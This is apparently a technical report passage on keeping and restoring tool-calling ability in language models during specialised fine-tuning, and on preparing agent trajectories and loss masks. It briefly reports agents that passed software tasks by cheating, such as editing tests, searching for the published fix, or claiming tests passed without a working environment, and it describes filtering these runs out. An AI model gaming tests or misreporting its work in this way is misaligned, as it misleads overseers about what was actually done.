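The clearest record of format failures disappearing comes from a benchmark of office tasks such as sending email and booking meetings. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that failures to follow the expected format dominated the 2024 results. The best agent then, GPT-4 in a text-based ReAct loop, completed 43% of 690 tasks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98%, and failures to follow ReAct had vanished. Styles and Miller credit both training for tool use and constrained decoding. They didn't test the two separately, and all the models in the new runs used a structured tool-calling interface, so the contribution of each is unknown. Corrections to the benchmark also made it easier, adding eight points to GPT-4's score.

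Weaker models in the same runs still often failed, even with a good interface. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, completed 31% of the tasks with the same interface and took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 39%.

A developer can use constrained decoding to decide whether training is necessary. The developer runs the base model with free-text thoughts, a "finish" tool, and invalid tokens masked during tool calls, then compares its success rate with its best result in a format it handles more easily. If the two are close and good enough for the product, these repairs suffice. This is most likely when there are few tools and almost every turn needs one.

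If nearly every call is valid but the tasks still fail, the model is making poor decisions, and more work on the format won't help. Qin and colleagues' own base model had this problem partway through its pretraining. Such a model needs training if it has to choose between similar tools, recover from errors or recognize when the work is done. If a model lost the ability to call tools during continued pretraining, merging its weights with those of a related model that still has it may avoid another training run, though this changes the weights.

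Training doesn't remove the need for constrained decoding. In Hu and Wu's experiment on the recipe task, only 72% of Qwen3-4B's output was valid JSON after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 100% when the same starting model used constrained decoding.

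## How specialised training breaks tool calling, and how it was recovered

Training can also remove a model's ability to call tools. Developers often adapt a post-trained model to one field by training it further on the field's texts or on worked answers, which may contain no tool calls. In two cases from 2026, continued pretraining on trading code and SFT on formal mathematics each made a model better at its subject but caused it to stop writing usable calls. Both teams call their starting model "base", but both models had already been post-trained and could call tools.

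### QuantCode: better code, unclosed tags

In *QuantCode Model*, Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich (2026) set out to turn Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a coding assistant for algorithmic trading. They collected 5 to 6 billion tokens of raw trading code from GitHub, with no conversations or instructions, and trained all the model's weights to predict it. The run covered about 9.4 billion tokens, or one and a half to two passes over the corpus.

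The next stage was SFT on about 800 examples, each pairing a request for a trading strategy with a program that had passed automatic checks. None of the examples contained a tool call.

QuantCode-Bench is a benchmark of 400 requests for trading strategies in Backtrader, a Python library. A program passes if it runs on historical data, makes at least one trade and, in GPT-5.4's judgment, does what the request asked. In the ten-turn version, the model receives feedback after each failed attempt and can try again.

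| Model | Solved on the first turn | Solved within ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| After continued pretraining | 32.3% | 32.5% |
| After continued pretraining and SFT | 58.3% | 79.5% |

After continued pretraining, the model did better on its first attempt but gained almost nothing from feedback. With nine extra turns, the original model solved about 100 more tasks, while the further-trained model solved one more. Chernysh and colleagues think training on raw code weakened the model's ability to follow instructions and use conversational feedback, but they ran no experiment to isolate this cause.

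None of these scores depends on a real tool call, because the benchmark software extracts the program from the model's ordinary text and delivers the feedback itself. The team discovered the damage to tool calls only when it prepared to deploy the model in a plugin for developers, where the model had to call tools directly. Both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model often left their tool-call tags unclosed. The parser couldn't read these calls, so the harness never ran them. The loop then stalled or fell back to plain text, which made a model that solved 79.5% of the benchmark unusable in the plugin.

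The first attempted repair was a weight merge, which averages two models parameter by parameter. Chernysh and colleagues merged the fine-tuned model with the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.65\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + 0.35\,\theta_{\text{start}}.$$

The merged model still wrote malformed tags. Only this ratio was tested, so a larger share of the starting model might have worked, probably with some loss of trading skill.

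They then fine-tuned the merged model on trajectories from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger post-trained model. The trajectories covered software engineering and trading strategies, weighted equally, and every tool call used the format the server required. They trained the model to reproduce everything the assistant had written, including the intermediate calls.

After this training, the parser accepted the model's calls again, so the model could attempt a second benchmark of about 200 tasks from real trading repositories, which the broken models couldn't. The starting model solved 23.7% of the tasks. The repaired model solved 16.3% when training used trajectories of up to 16,000 tokens, and 13.0% with a limit of 32,000. It had already seen billions of tokens of trading code, which should, if anything, have given it an advantage on these repositories.

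Chernysh and colleagues conclude that the training restored the syntax of tool calls but not the skill of using them. That is plausible, but they judged the syntax by inspection and did not record what share of calls parsed. Even rare broken calls add up over a long task, so remaining format errors could explain part of the drop in performance.

They suggest three reasons why the longer trajectories did worse. Long runs may contain more repeated failures, a few long runs may dominate the training signal, and their later steps depend on decisions that the smaller model wouldn't have made. But the gap between the two versions is only six or seven tasks, which could be chance. The drop from the starting model is about 15 tasks or more, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

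Running the broken model on the repository tasks with constrained decoding would have made it close its tags and shown how well it chose actions before the recovery training. Without that result, it isn't clear whether the specialization or the recovery training caused more of the damage.

### Goedel-Prover-V2: recovery from 100 trajectories

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complete collapse in Goedel-Prover-V2. This model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B with SFT on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then with reinforcement learning on Lean problems.

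Chung and colleagues measured tool use with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which covers everyday tools such as weather services and databases. Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4% on four types of single-turn task before the mathematical SFT and 4.6% after it. The final version, after reinforcement learning, scored 18.1%, so the SFT stage caused the drop.

They first tried merging the SFT version with Qwen3-32B, testing the full range of mixtures in steps of 10%. They used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. As the share of Qwen3-32B rose, tool calls returned but proofs got worse, and no mixture kept both skills at full strength. Going all the way back to Qwen3-32B would lose most of the proving ability. With 32 attempts per problem, the specialized model solved 84% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and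 Qwen3-32B solved 14%.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) also found discouraging results for merging in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They merged three specialized models, each with the model it was trained from. In two cases, adding even a small share of the earlier model made performance worse. They suspect that heavy training had moved the weights too far apart for averaging to work.

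The alternative was to train on Lean trajectories with tool calls, but no available model could write them. Qwen3-32B could search for theorems but hardly ever produced a valid proof, while Goedel-Prover-V2 could prove theorems but no longer searched. Chung and colleagues therefore split the work between them:

1. Qwen3-32B worked on about 250,000 problems with a search tool for Mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems. Only about 0.4% of its final proofs compiled.
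2. The researchers kept its reasoning, searches and results, and discarded the proof.
3. Goedel-Prover-V2 read this material and wrote a new proof. The share that compiled rose to 21%.
4. A filter kept a trajectory only if the proof compiled and used at least one theorem that the search had found.

This produced 18,000 trajectories. The best-known result uses only 100 of them, selected to favor varied searches and proofs that used more of the retrieved theorems, and to balance trajectories with one, two, three or more calls. Training went through this set 128 times, or about 50 updates of 256 examples each.

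The table gives the results in percent. The two proof benchmarks allow 32 attempts per problem.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | After mathematical SFT | + 100 trajectories | + 1,000 | + 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn calls | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| No call when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| ProofNet (university mathematics) | 13.4 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
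| MiniF2F (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 85.3 |

Training on one hundred Lean trajectories restored most of the model's ability to call unrelated tools. It also made the model slightly better at ProofNet, because it could now look up theorems. Of the 48 ProofNet problems it solved, 36 had a proof that used a retrieved theorem the model had never named when working without the tool. On MiniF2F, its score fell by two points with the smallest training set.

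The second row shows the main side effect of the repair. When none of the available tools suited the request, the repaired model called one anyway in 78% of cases, compared with 20% for Qwen3-32B. The broken model correctly made no call in 95.8% of cases, but this means little because it hardly ever calls tools at all. Chung and colleagues attribute the repaired model's unnecessary calls to its training data, in which every trajectory included a search and none showed a case where making no call was right.

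Training on more trajectories of the same kind reduced the unneeded calls, but perhaps only because the model became less inclined to use unfamiliar tools. With 120,000 trajectories, it correctly made no call in 67% of cases. But as the number of trajectories grew, its accuracy on simple Python functions fell from 93.5% to 83.8%, and its multi-turn score fell to 2%.

Performance on multi-turn tasks recovered least. The headline figures of 89.4% and 83.8% exclude these tasks, so the claim that 100 trajectories restored tool use holds only for single calls. In its best result, with 1,000 trajectories, the model regained less than half of its original multi-turn score. QuantCode's repair had the same weakness, producing readable calls but poor results on long tasks.

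### Why post-trained skills go first

Neither team tested why tool calling was so fragile, and the best available clue comes from a study of other skills. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four post-trained models on new documents, either 5,000 invented news stories or about 3,200 biomedical texts, and then tested seven skills the models already had.

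Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned a good deal from the news stories, with its score on questions about them rising from 15% to 41%. Its scores for following instructions, mathematics and programming fell sharply, while a broad reasoning test hardly changed:

| Skill | Base model | Post-trained model | After training on the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
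| Mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| General reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |

The skills that had gained the most from post-training lost the most afterwards. Across the seven skills, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Seven skills is a small sample, and the correlation is inflated a little because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score. But the pattern also held in reverse. Qwen3-8B scored lower than its base version on BIG-Bench Hard, and training on the news stories raised its score from 47% to 54%, close to the base version's 57%. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

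They didn't test tool calling. But models learn much of it in post-training, so if this account is right, tool calling should be among the first skills a model loses. The account also fits what happened to QuantCode after continued pretraining, when the model stopped benefiting from feedback and began to leave tags unclosed, as base models do.

The account doesn't predict how large the loss will be, and sometimes it is small. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned seven post-trained models on legal and medical data and found tool use mostly stable. The worst result was a relative drop of 7.2% for Llama models after instruction tuning on legal data, mainly from failures in multi-turn calls. Their SFT set had 60,000 examples, half of them general, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on 1.8 million examples on one subject. The smaller amount of training could well explain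 the smaller loss. The general data is a weaker explanation, because removing it from the legal mixture had no consistent effect on how much the models forgot.

### Suppressed or erased

Chung and colleagues argue that the mathematical training suppressed tool calling without erasing it. The idea has a precedent in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which treats performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. On this account, a model can lose task alignment and still keep the knowledge.

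Their case rests on three observations. Recovery needed only 100 trajectories and didn't improve with more. The recovery carried over from Lean to unrelated tools. In the merging experiments, models began to mention tools well before they could execute a call.

Transfer is the most persuasive of these, although Chung and colleagues overstate one part of it. They describe the training calls as Lean-specific XML and the test calls as JSON, but their system prompt asks for a JSON object inside tool-call tags, which is Qwen3's usual format. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of transfer between formats, but it does show transfer between tools. The training data had one tool with a single text argument, and the model went on to fill in several arguments for tools that weren't in that data. It could hardly have learned this from 100 theorem searches.

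The speed of recovery is weaker evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2 had kept some of its tool-calling ability, because tool-call syntax may be easy to learn from scratch. Santillana's VectraYX-1B needed about 2,200 steps to learn well-formed calls, far more than the 50 or so updates here, but it is a much smaller model. A fair control would be a base model of similar size that had seen no tool calls, trained on the same 100 trajectories. If it also reached 80%, the quick recovery would not be evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2 had kept any of that ability.

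The mentions of tools in merged models prove least. Part of every merged model's weights came from Qwen3-32B, which had never lost the ability.

QuantCode also offers evidence for suppression, though Chernysh and colleagues don't present it that way. After continued pretraining, extra turns with feedback let the model solve one more task, but after SFT on 800 single-turn examples, they let it solve about 85 more. Those examples contained no feedback or corrections, so the model can't have learned from them how to use feedback. Returning to the conversational format seems to have been enough to restore that skill. The same SFT left the tags broken, so training can restore one suppressed skill without restoring another.

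The loss of multi-turn tool use is harder to explain as suppression. If the ability had only been suppressed, training on trajectories with real tool calls should have restored all of it, but in both cases it restored only part. Some of the ability may be gone, the recovery data may have been too narrow, or the recovery training may itself have done harm. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

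Research on factual memory suggests that suppression and erasure can occur together. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained small models on new facts and tracked their memory of old ones. At first, the training shifted the models' internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The facts became inaccessible, but the differences between them survived. Smaller changes, specific to each fact, built up more slowly and did permanent damage.

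They then trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts and removed one direction from the change to each weight matrix, the one that accounted for most of that change. This restored most of the lost facts without retraining, while removing a random direction had no effect.

The same edit would test tool calling directly. It needs only the weights from before and after specialization, and both sets are public for Goedel-Prover-V2. If tool calls returned without any training on trajectories, the ability must have survived specialization. If single calls returned but multi-turn scores didn't, the loss of multi-turn ability would look more like erosion. However, a negative result would be hard to interpret, because a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8 million examples is very different from the models in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

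### A checklist for preserving tool calls

Most of the evidence below concerns skills other than tool calling, so each measure needs checking on the model at hand.

1. **Measure tool use before training.** Run the starting model in the harness you will deploy. Record missing calls, the valid-call rate, unneeded calls, multi-turn success and whole tasks solved. Without these figures, you can't tell how much a repair has recovered.

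2. **Repeat the test on every checkpoint.** QuantCode's own benchmark improved while its tool calls broke. Keep the earlier checkpoints too, since later ones aren't better at everything. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in five domains, even the best checkpoint failed some tasks that others had solved.

3. **Lower the learning rate first.** This is the cheapest measure. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a gentler setting that kept the instruction-following score at 77 instead of 66. The score on the new material was 36 instead of 41.

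4. **Give domain text the form of a dialogue.** Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, turned sentences into small exercises, such as an instruction to fill in a missing phrase and a response that supplies it. Plain next-token training took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on questions about news articles from 34.7 to 0.2, and the exercises kept it above 35. Only one of their eight plain training runs collapsed like this, however, and they trained small models and tested only question answering.

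5. **Consider distillation in place of next-token training.** In Padmanabhan and colleagues' method, a frozen copy of the starting model predicts each sentence with the preceding text in view. The model in training learns to match those predictions without seeing that text, so it has to absorb the content. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 44 on the new material this way and kept an instruction-following score of 78, which beats ordinary fine-tuning on both counts.

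6. **Mix tool trajectories into the specialization data.** General chat data is not a reliable substitute, judging by Thede and colleagues' mixed results. Include tasks that need several turns, errors that the agent corrects, and requests that need no tool. Neither QuantCode nor Goedel-Prover-V2 tested this, but the gaps in their recovery point to what was missing.

7. **Treat LoRA and merging as a dial.** LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Thede and colleagues found that both methods reduced forgetting and reduced the gain in the new domain along with it. If you merge, test a range of ratios.

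8. **If calls break anyway, start with the decoder.** Constrained decoding may be enough. If training is still necessary, consider having the starting model write the trajectories. Chung and colleagues did this for everything but the final proofs, and their model recovered its single calls with very little data.

9. **Check what the recovery cost.** Training on tool calls can cause forgetting too. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT on tool-use data lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 74.8. Test the domain skill again as well, or the repair may undo the reason for specializing.

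10. **Ask whether one model has to do both jobs.** The procedure that produced the Lean trajectories was itself a working pair, in which Qwen3-32B called the tools and Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote the proofs. Running two models costs more memory and adds delay, but the general model keeps its tool calling because nobody retrains it.

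## Preparing trajectories and fine-tuning on them

Goedel-Prover-V2 regained the ability to make single tool calls after fine-tuning on 100 trajectories, probably because it could call tools before its mathematical training. A base model may never have had that ability, so its training data has to show the whole loop: when to call a tool, how to write the call, what to do after an error, and when to stop. A mistake at almost any step in preparing this data can leave the model with its original faults.

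### Collecting trajectories

Trajectories usually come from a stronger model working in a real harness. *SWE-Lego* (2026) ran Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large post-trained coding model, on software bugs for up to 100 turns each, then fine-tuned the already post-trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the resulting trajectories.

The stronger model sometimes made avoidable mistakes when viewing part of a file, such as passing the line range as a string or asking for lines past the end of the file. After the researchers changed the harness to correct such arguments, the average run shortened from 66.6 to 62.5 turns, but the share of usable trajectories rose only from 29% to 30% on a sample of 100 tasks. A harness that corrects calls should also save the corrected version in the trajectory, so that the training data doesn't pair malformed calls with good results. The model also searched the project's version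 history for the published fix, so the researchers removed that history.

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, built sequences of compatible tool calls, ran them, and only then had a language model write user requests that each sequence would answer. Of 3,203 candidate sequences, 616 (19%) failed when run, even though a program had already checked that each tool's inputs were available. This is a good reason to run the tools, because trajectories with imagined tool results would hide such failures.

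### Filtering

Trajectories from strong models still need cleaning. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a research agent, found that they frequently contained repeated text, misspelled tool names, arguments that wouldn't parse and calls to tools that didn't exist. Some runs also failed to retry after an error. Fine-tuning is supposed to remove most of these failures, but a student model will copy them if they stay in its training data. The MiroThinker team used rules to remove them. The team started from Qwen3 checkpoints but doesn't say whether they were base models.

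*OffSeeker* (2026), which also trained a research agent, checked trajectories for four problems: failed tool results, broken structure, wrong answers, and poor overall quality as judged by a language model. Running the rule-based checks first makes sense because they take less compute than the language model and leave it fewer trajectories to judge.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, gives counts for one such filter. Of 34,269 software trajectories, the filter removed 3,067 that contained private file paths, 254 with what looked like passwords or keys, and 34 whose closing message still described unfinished work. Each of those 34 is a demonstration of premature termination. The filter also rejected any trajectory that claimed a test had passed if it was recorded without a working test environment.

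It isn't clear that failed runs should be removed from the training data. *SWE-Lego* first dropped about 500 runs that had passed by cheating, for example by editing the tests, and the 8B model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 runs that had found the right file but not fixed the bug raised the score to 42.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so these gains are only three and six more tasks solved, and either could be chance. Still, the second result suggests that partly successful runs don't do much harm.

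### Matching the deployment format

Every trajectory then has to be converted to the chat template that the finished model will use. The stronger model's own template, tool-call syntax and instructions should all be removed. The ZGCM team found that a mismatch between the training format and the deployment format substantially hurt its agents, though it gives no figures. Its conversion program checks that each call has a matching result and a unique identifier, and that each conversation ends with a complete assistant turn. The program also deletes instructions that contradict the new format. It repairs broken records only when it is clear which result belongs to which call, and discards the other broken ones.

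The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models from the company Poolside, warns that differences as small as a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after deployment. Poolside was concerned about its reinforcement learning stage, where a separate program assembled the conversations. Poolside now renders the conversation with the production template after every turn and requires an exact match. The same comparison works for SFT data and takes a few lines of code.

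Some templates delete the model's earlier thoughts from the conversation, while Laguna's keeps them all. If a model is trained with its earlier thoughts in context but deployed without them, its context no longer matches its training data from the second turn onward.

### Requests that need no tool, and recoveries from errors

When every training example contains a tool call, the model may learn to call tools even when none fits, as Goedel-Prover-V2 did after its recovery training. The Laguna team had a related problem with its early data, where the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or replaced it with degenerate text when it was offered no tools. The team solved this by balancing the presence of tools and reasoning across subjects.

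The Laguna case concerns prompts with no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about prompts whose tools don't fit the request. It would be prudent to include both kinds in the training data. For the weather tool, some conversations would omit the tool definition, and others would include it but have the user ask for the capital of France.

Errors need more care, because the model should learn the recovery without learning the mistake. Suppose the stronger model first asks for the temperature in "kelvin", gets an error, and then asks in Celsius. Deleting the first call would leave the model no correction to learn from. *SWE-Lego* kept such calls in the context but didn't train on them. A program searched the tool results for error messages and excluded the call before each one from training, unless the error came from running tests or reproducing the bug, since those errors are part of the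 work.

The researchers tested this on two model sizes, with and without another change to the training order. Excluding the faulty calls improved results by 2.0 to 3.0 points in all four comparisons. That consistency makes the result more convincing than the small gains from filtering. Excluding these calls might also counter the tendency to copy failed calls that Gumaan measured, since each example contains a failed call and trains the model to write a different one.

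Strong models may make too few mistakes to teach a student how to recover, or not the mistakes the student would make. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) planted wrong turns in its trajectories. It kept them in the context but trained only on the correct steps, including those that led back from a wrong turn. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phone screens, let the student act until it made an error, then had a stronger model take over. This takes more work, but the errors are the student's own. With a base model, this method would have to wait until a first round of SFT has produced a student that can act at all.

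### Mixing in general data

An agent also has to follow instructions and reason about its subject, which a base model hasn't learned to do reliably. General data can teach these skills, either before the trajectories or mixed with them. *ZGCM-1* compared the two schedules and found that joint training produced better agents. Its starting model was a base model in this report's sense, though midtraining had already included instructions and trajectories. Only 3.5% of its 4.9 million SFT examples were trajectories, but they made up a larger share of the tokens because they are long.

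The ZGCM team reports that joint training did better, but not by how much. The recipe also wasn't enough to make the model good at every kind of agent work. The model answered 63% of questions on a web research benchmark, but the best model in the family fixed 2 of 50 software bugs and completed 2 of 89 terminal tasks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACLArena* that training on tasks in a strict sequence can weaken skills learned earlier. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web search, online shopping and instruction following, in that order. The search and shopping stages used tools, and each began with SFT because the base model couldn't write structured calls, then continued with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on search questions reached 45.2% after the search stage but fell to 14.6% after the shopping stage, close to the base model's 13.3%. It rose to 33.5% after the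 final stage, which involved no searching.

They also trained a specialist for each subject, pooled the specialists' successful trajectories and fine-tuned the base model on the pool.

| Training from Qwen3-8B-Base | Search questions | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in that subject | 49.9% | 33.2% |
| Pooled data, sampled at random | 48.2% | 5.9% |
| Pooled data, equal shares per subject | 48.0% | 10.1% |

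Training on the pooled data preserved nearly all of the search skill but little of the shopping skill. Shopping may need more data, or the reinforcement learning that the specialist received, because its tasks use up to fifteen tools and the search tasks use only one. Mixing the two kinds of data in equal shares helped somewhat. A model trained on a mixture therefore needs a separate test for each kind of task, because its average score can be good even if it never learned one of the skills.

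The general data needs filtering as well. The ZGCM team cut one pool from about 2.08 million examples to 1.15 million, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 67.8 to 68.8, but one coding score fell from 73.8 to 67.6. The Laguna report gives the non-agent share of its SFT tokens as 15% in one place and 22% in another. Laguna had already gone through broad midtraining, and a base model that hasn't probably needs a larger share.

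### The masked loss

SFT uses the pretraining loss with a switch on each token:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

The loss mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. The mask applies to the token being predicted. Code that mistakenly applies it to the preceding token will skip the first token of every model turn, which may be the one that opens a tool call, and train the model on whatever token follows the end of the turn.

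A token should have $m_t = 1$ if the model will have to generate it at deployment. In the weather lookup, the mask looks like this:

| Part of the text | Who supplies it | $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and tool definition | Developer | 0 |
| Question about Paris | User | 0 |
| Header that opens the assistant's turn | Template | 0 |
| Thought and its tags | Model | 1 |
| Opening tool-call tag, JSON and closing tag | Model | 1 |
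| End-of-turn token | Model | 1 |
| The result, 22, with its tags and header | Harness | 0 |
| Header that opens the next assistant turn | Template | 0 |
| "The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C." | Model | 1 |
| End-of-turn token | Model | 1 |

Some templates, including Laguna's, write the opening thinking tag themselves. In that case the tag gets a 0.

*TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains an agent on physics problems, points out that the loss mask is separate from the attention mask. The model still attends to the question and the tool result, which influence its predictions, but it isn't trained to write them.

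*TriPhysBench* averages the loss within each trajectory before averaging across trajectories, so a token in a 100-token trajectory counts 100 times as much as one in a 10,000-token trajectory. Dividing the batch's total loss by its number of trained tokens gives every token equal weight, but a few long trajectories can then dominate. Chernysh and colleagues gave this as one explanation for the poor results from their longer trajectories.

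NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel*, a recipe for training the base model Qwen2.5-3B, trains on 127 of the 502 tokens in its sample conversation. Before training, the guide asks the base model for Apple's stock price and supplies a suitable tool. Instead of calling it, the model writes that it is looking up the price, invents a web page that gives it as $135, and repeats the page until it runs out of tokens. Training on the 127 tokens therefore has to correct the missing call, the invented data and the failure to stop.

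### Why each tool-calling turn needs training

NVIDIA's software has an option to train only on the last assistant turn. In the weather example, the model would then train on only a single sentence of prose and its end-of-turn token. It would learn to answer questions about the temperature without looking it up. The option is safe only if each tool-calling turn is also the last turn of some other example.

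The end-of-turn token is just as important, but it barely affects the average loss. Suppose a turn has 127 trained tokens, and the model gives 126 of them a probability of 0.95 but the end-of-turn token only 0.01. The loss is only about 0.09, yet the model will continue past the end of its call 99 times in 100. If the mask excludes the end-of-turn token, the loss falls to about 0.05 and training won't correct the fault.

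The placement of the end token in the training data also matters. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to check their own answers. Each example ended if the check confirmed the answer, but continued with a revision instead of an end token if the check found an error. An agent's training data can follow the same rule, so that a final answer comes only after a result showing that the work is done.

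### Why tool outputs are normally masked

Base models already tend to invent tool results, and training them to predict the tool results in trajectories would reinforce that habit. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to post-training, warns that a web agent trained this way makes up page contents and confirmation screens while its loss falls smoothly. A model properly trained to emit an end-of-turn token would often stop before inventing a result. Masking tool results is still safer, and it keeps long web pages and log files from outweighing the model's own tokens in the loss.

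*ACC* (2026) argues that masking prevents a model from learning to combine evidence scattered over many turns, because the model learns to use a tool result only through the tokens that come after it, mostly those of the next action. That claim seems too strong, since the model is also trained on the final answer, which may depend on every earlier result. But a long trajectory has dozens of local decisions and only one final answer, so the training signal for combining evidence is weak.

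Whether to train on the thoughts is less settled. Ouajdi and colleagues compared the two options on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They call these "base" models, but both have a thinking mode, so they were probably post-trained. The table gives the share of 200 test tasks on which the model produced any final answer.

| Model | Before training | Thoughts masked | Thoughts trained |
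|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.0% | 59.5% | 35.0% |
| 9B | 53.5% | 86.0% | 17.5% |

Training on the thoughts was worse than no training. However, a language model had written these thoughts to explain existing tool calls, so they may have been poor examples of how to decide on a call. The starting models could also already reason, whereas a base model that never trains on thoughts may not write any. For a base model, the sensible default is to train on thoughts that the stronger model wrote while working, and to mask any added later.

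### Control tokens the model has never seen

A model's vocabulary often includes control tokens that never occur in the pretraining text. Training adjusts a token's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, only when that token appears. The embedding of a new tool-call token may therefore still hold its random initial values when SFT begins.

The two Laguna models reacted differently. The smaller one, with 33 billion parameters, learned its new tokens from random values without trouble. In the larger one, with 226 billion, the mismatch between new and ordinary tokens caused sudden spikes in the training updates and left parts of the network unused. Poolside's remedy has two steps. First, each new embedding starts as the average of the embeddings of the $k$ ordinary tokens that would spell it:

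$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

The opening thinking tag, for instance, splits into three fragments, so its embedding starts as the mean of their embeddings. A 100-step warm-up then trains only the input embeddings and the output layer. Poolside says this gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted calls from the start, but it doesn't give error rates.

LoRA normally leaves the embeddings fixed, so a random embedding would stay random. The embeddings and output layer therefore need to be trained along with the LoRA weights. The alternative is to write the tags as ordinary text, which ASAP did with base models and no training.

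An embedding that doesn't change isn't always a problem. Santillana's VectraYX-1B learned to write well-formed calls even though the embedding of its tool-call token hardly changed. The rest of the network learned when to use the token.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Published settings vary too much to copy. *SWE-Lego* trained all the weights for four passes over the data, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for the 8B model and half that for the 32B model. Ouajdi and colleagues used LoRA on 1,000 examples, with three passes at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Trying several learning rates on a small sample takes little compute. The calls the model generates should decide between them, because the loss can look good even when the model keeps generating after it should stop. NVIDIA's recipe can generate and score tool calls at each validation step, but its default way of splitting the model across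 several processors disables this.

### Mistakes that bring the failures back

The easiest mistake to miss is an empty mask, which leaves no tokens to train on. TRL, a widely used training library, finds the assistant's tokens by looking for markers in the chat template, and Verma found that Qwen3.5's template has none. Some versions of TRL then stop with an error, but others set the mask to zero everywhere and continue the run without teaching the model anything. Adding the markers to the template fixes this, and counting the trained tokens before starting the run confirms that the mask isn't empty.

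*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) trained a shopping agent from the post-trained Qwen3-4B and had the same problem with missing markers, along with two others. The standard template produced text that differed from the recorded conversations by about 20 tokens. A common masking tool also misidentified where the assistant's turns ended, because the template had removed the end-of-turn token from all but the last turn. The team switched to another program for both formatting and masking.

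Truncating a trajectory that exceeds the length limit removes its last closing tags, its final answer and its end-of-turn token. If the software then adds an end-of-document token after the cut, the model learns to stop in the middle of a call. The ZGCM team sets overlong examples aside for this reason. In NVIDIA's recipe, the length limit has no effect until truncation is switched on, so a developer may unexpectedly train on overlong examples or on truncated ones.

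| Mistake | Failure it brings back | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mask is zero everywhere | All of them, since the model doesn't change | Count the trained tokens in every example |
| End-of-turn token masked, often because the same token serves as padding | Running on, invented observations | Confirm that every trained turn ends with a trained end-of-turn token |
| Only the last turn trained | Missing calls | Compare the number of trained calls with the number in the data |
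| Tool outputs trained | Invented observations | Print only the trained tokens and search for results |
| Different template at deployment | Empty output, malformed calls | Render one long conversation both ways and compare the tokens |
| Tool definitions missing from the training text | Invented tool names | Search for each tool's definition before its first call |
| Truncated examples | Unclosed tags, premature termination | Confirm that every example ends with a complete assistant turn |
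| A call in every example | Unneeded calls | Test requests that no available tool fits |
| Control tokens left at random values | Missing or malformed calls | Compare their embeddings, and the probability of a call, before and after training |

If calls still look broken after training, the first thing to check should be the raw output. Poolside traced some apparent misuse of control tokens to the parser, which dropped text whenever the server delivered more than one token at a time.

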